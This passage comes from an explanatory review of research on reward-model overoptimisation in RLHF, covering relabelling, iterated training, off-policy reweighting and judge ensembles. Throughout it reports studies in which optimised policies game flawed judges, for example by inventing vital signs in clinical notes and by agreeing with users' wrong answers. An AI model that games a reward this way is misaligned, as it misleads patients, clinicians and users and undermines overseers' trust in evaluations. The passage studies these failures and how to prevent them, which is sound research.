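| Quality, as graded by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, as scored by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge gave its highest average score to the model that invented the most. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of labels is 0.049 to 0.150 for quality and 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points for invented vital signs.

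This supports the theory in one important respect, because the policy learned to exploit a rare error without the exact optimisation that the proofs assume. The training was brief and used only 32 comparisons between notes that the starting model had written. The harm depended on the amount of training. After 32 updates with either kind of label, only 0.5% of notes had three or more invented vital signs.

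The size of the envelope's advantage is much less certain. With starting-model labels, one seed produced 26 bad notes out of 64, far more than the others. When the team kept the labelled notes and scoring rules from one seed and repeated the training twice, envelope labels led to 10 bad notes in 128, modestly fewer than the 15 with starting-model labels.

The starting model's labels also revealed more than the rare-output theory would suggest. Dandapanthula and colleagues print the rewritten rules for one seed, and under both versions the judge should not credit invented vital signs. The rules based on the starting model's notes reduce the score for that element, while those based on the envelope's notes set it to zero. The two kinds of labels therefore differed in the severity of the resulting penalty, and not simply in whether they exposed the fault.

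Labelling notes from the judge-optimised model without the envelope's reweighting was simpler and did at least as well. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs with this method, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the starting model. The two methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common, because the team had set the envelope to accept about 80% of the judge-optimised model's notes. The benefit in this task came from labelling the optimised model's notes.

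### Agreeing with a user's mistake

The second experiment is closer to the mathematical model. A language model answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer, and it can give only the correct answer or the user's. The researchers checked the correct answers against primary web sources, so the true reward doesn't depend on another model. They also gave the model a factual snippet about each question, which kept its initial error rate at 3.1%.

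The judge rewards agreement with the user. Optimising it at $\beta = 4$ raises the error rate to 37.7%. The table shows the effect of replacing the judge's scores with labels on the labelled answers, for 58 questions with two answers each.

| Source of labels | Error after 256 labels | Average labels until all 116 answers have one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | At least 14,200 |
| Judge-optimised model | 4.8% | 1,055 |
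| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

When the data to label come from the starting model, 97% of the labels are for the correct answer, so they seldom correct the score that causes the harm. When the data come from the envelope, about half of the labels are for the wrong answer.

The experiment agrees closely with the theory partly because it shares the theory's assumptions. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policy from the formula instead of training one. The probabilities and the judge's errors come from real language models, but the experiment does not test whether training would reach the same policy.

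Reweighting matters more when a judge overrates different faults by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The judge-optimised model nearly always produced the output scored 8, so labelling its outputs corrected only that fault, while the envelope found all four. Labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs also misses good answers that the judge underrates, because optimisation makes those answers rarer.

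### New labels in every round

A developer could instead correct one fault, train again and label whatever the new policy produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this approach over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and they trained a new reward model and a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million.

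After one round, the gold score collapsed under strong optimisation, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model. After four rounds with restarts from the starting model, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

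Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this could be due to the amount of data, since the pooled set is four times as large by the fourth round. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number. The improvement must therefore come at least partly from labelling answers closer to those the policy gives during training, as the theory of coverage predicts.

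Relabelling did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. The most reliable procedure restarted from the original model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, because a policy whose answers have become less varied has less to learn from.

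Several rounds may pass before new labels have much effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies an unwanted bias that RLHF amplifies. Each extra round added GPT-4.1's rankings of four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. In the second and third rounds, the policy's bias grew as fast as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and only the fifth largely suppressed the growth, but answer quality also improved less as a result.

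Repeated relabelling also faces a theoretical objection. The policy produces the answers that train its next reward model, so it influences its own future reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, derive the term that this influence adds to the policy's gradient (the direction in which training should change the policy). Standard iterated training omits this term, and they show that the omission can lead to what they call alignment collapse. More labels therefore do not guarantee safety if the policy alone determines which answers are labelled.

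### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to obtain the benefit of new data without new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a comparison between answers $y$ and $y'$ has weight

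$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)\,\pi_i(y'\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_1(y'\mid x)}.$$

With these weights, the average loss on the old comparisons equals, in expectation, the average loss on new comparisons from the current policy. In the three-answer example, after training with $\tau = 0.1$, a comparison between A and C counts 6.9 times as much as before. No weighting can help if the dataset contains no comparison with C.

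Large weights make the fit unstable, because a few comparisons dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$, so the same precision requires roughly $W^2$ times as many comparisons. $W$ can be very large for language models. If training has made each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole answer is about 14,000 times as likely, and a comparison between two such answers has a weight of about 190 million.

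They therefore flatten the weights. Their formula divides by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, 90% from the old policy and 10% from the new one, and raises the result to the power 0.001. The mixture keeps the ratio below 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A comparison that is a million times less likely under the new policy than under the old one still has a weight of 0.986. In the language-model experiments, the method therefore weights every comparison almost equally.

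The results were still good. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and three seeds, a policy trained with three successive reward models beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, based on a single run, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Total training time rose by about a fifth.

Other changes probably account for much of the gain, because the weight differences are so small. The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training, 67.5% when only the reference point was moved, and 71.7% with the full method. No reported comparison includes a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, which would isolate the effect of the weighting. Less flattening did not consistently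 raise the win rate, which ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% in no clear order for powers between 0.001 and 0.03.

The better evidence for reweighting comes from Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem with a two-dimensional action, where the true reward rose and then fell under standard training. With the full weights, training came close to the best policy in three stages. This supports the theory for cases where the data still cover the actions the policy takes. In language tasks, where the weights are most extreme, full correction would need far more data.

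Reweighting needs no new labels but can use only the answers already in the data, while relabelling can reveal an error that no earlier comparison contained. The two studies used different models, tasks and penalties, so they do not show which method gives better policies.

### Averaging several reward models

Another defence is to combine the scores of several reward models, as McKinney and colleagues did in the two-room grid. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are limits or approximations of one formula. If $r$ is the score from a randomly chosen member of the ensemble, the combined score is

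$$-\tau \log \mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

This approaches the average score when $\tau$ is large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance.

Suppose four reward models score answer C at 1.2 and a fifth scores it at −1. The average is 0.76, the lowest is −1, and the formula with $\tau = 0.5$ gives −0.22. All three are below A's score of 1, so the greedy policy avoids C. But if all five models score C at 1.1, every rule returns 1.1 and the policy picks C.

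Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse which errors survive averaging. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term but not the correlated part. In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

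Disagreement between judges is a poor warning sign because it measures only the errors that averaging reduces. Its expected size is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, which falls to zero as the judges' errors become identical. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If all the judges overrate an answer by 2, they give it the same scores that accurate judges would give an answer that was better by 2. Finding such an error requires outside evidence, such as expert labels.

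They then bound the regret from choosing the best of $K$ answers by average score, relative to the best answer among the $K$. If large average errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, in a precise sense called sub-Gaussian, the expected regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The bound grows very slowly with $K$, but $v$ can be much larger than the ordinary variance when errors are rare. Suppose all the judges share the 2.1 error on C. The variance under $D$ is 0.044, and using it for $v$ with 300 samples would give a bound of 1.41. The actual regret is 1.90, because 300 samples almost always include C. The smallest valid $v$ is 0.47, which gives a bound of 4.6, more than twice the largest possible regret. Afrin and Shihab warn that variance alone does not justify the bound.

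In their experiment, averaging the judges' scores helped modestly. A small model produced 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges chose one answer per problem. The average of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat it. The average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The team also calculated a guaranteed limit on regret that does not rely on the sub-Gaussian assumption. With 80 pairs of labelled answers the limit was too loose to be informative, and a useful one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

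Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles improved more and approached the results of pooling all the data.

### When a model stands in for the true reward

A gold model makes regret measurable, but it is also a learned reward with its own errors. If both it and the smaller reward model score long answers too highly, for example, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve, and the experiment will understate the regret that people would experience. Gold labels can also be less noisy than human ones. In the main experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better one, whereas people sometimes prefer the worse answer.

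The choice of stand-in can change the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families that they had kept out of the ensembles. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other. A regret figure for open-ended tasks therefore means little without evidence that the stand-in agrees with people.

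Repeating an experiment with a different stand-in gives some protection. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and evaluation in one test, and their method won 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for standard training. Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the clinical-note experiment with older models writing and judging the notes, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. Labels from the starting model reduced it to 17.4%, and envelope labels reduced it to 0.2%.

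That repeat used a single seed, but the measure is fairly robust. Anyone can check whether a blood pressure reading appears in a transcript, so counting invented readings depends less on the grader's judgement than scoring overall quality does. Physicians would still need to judge whether the notes are safe to use.
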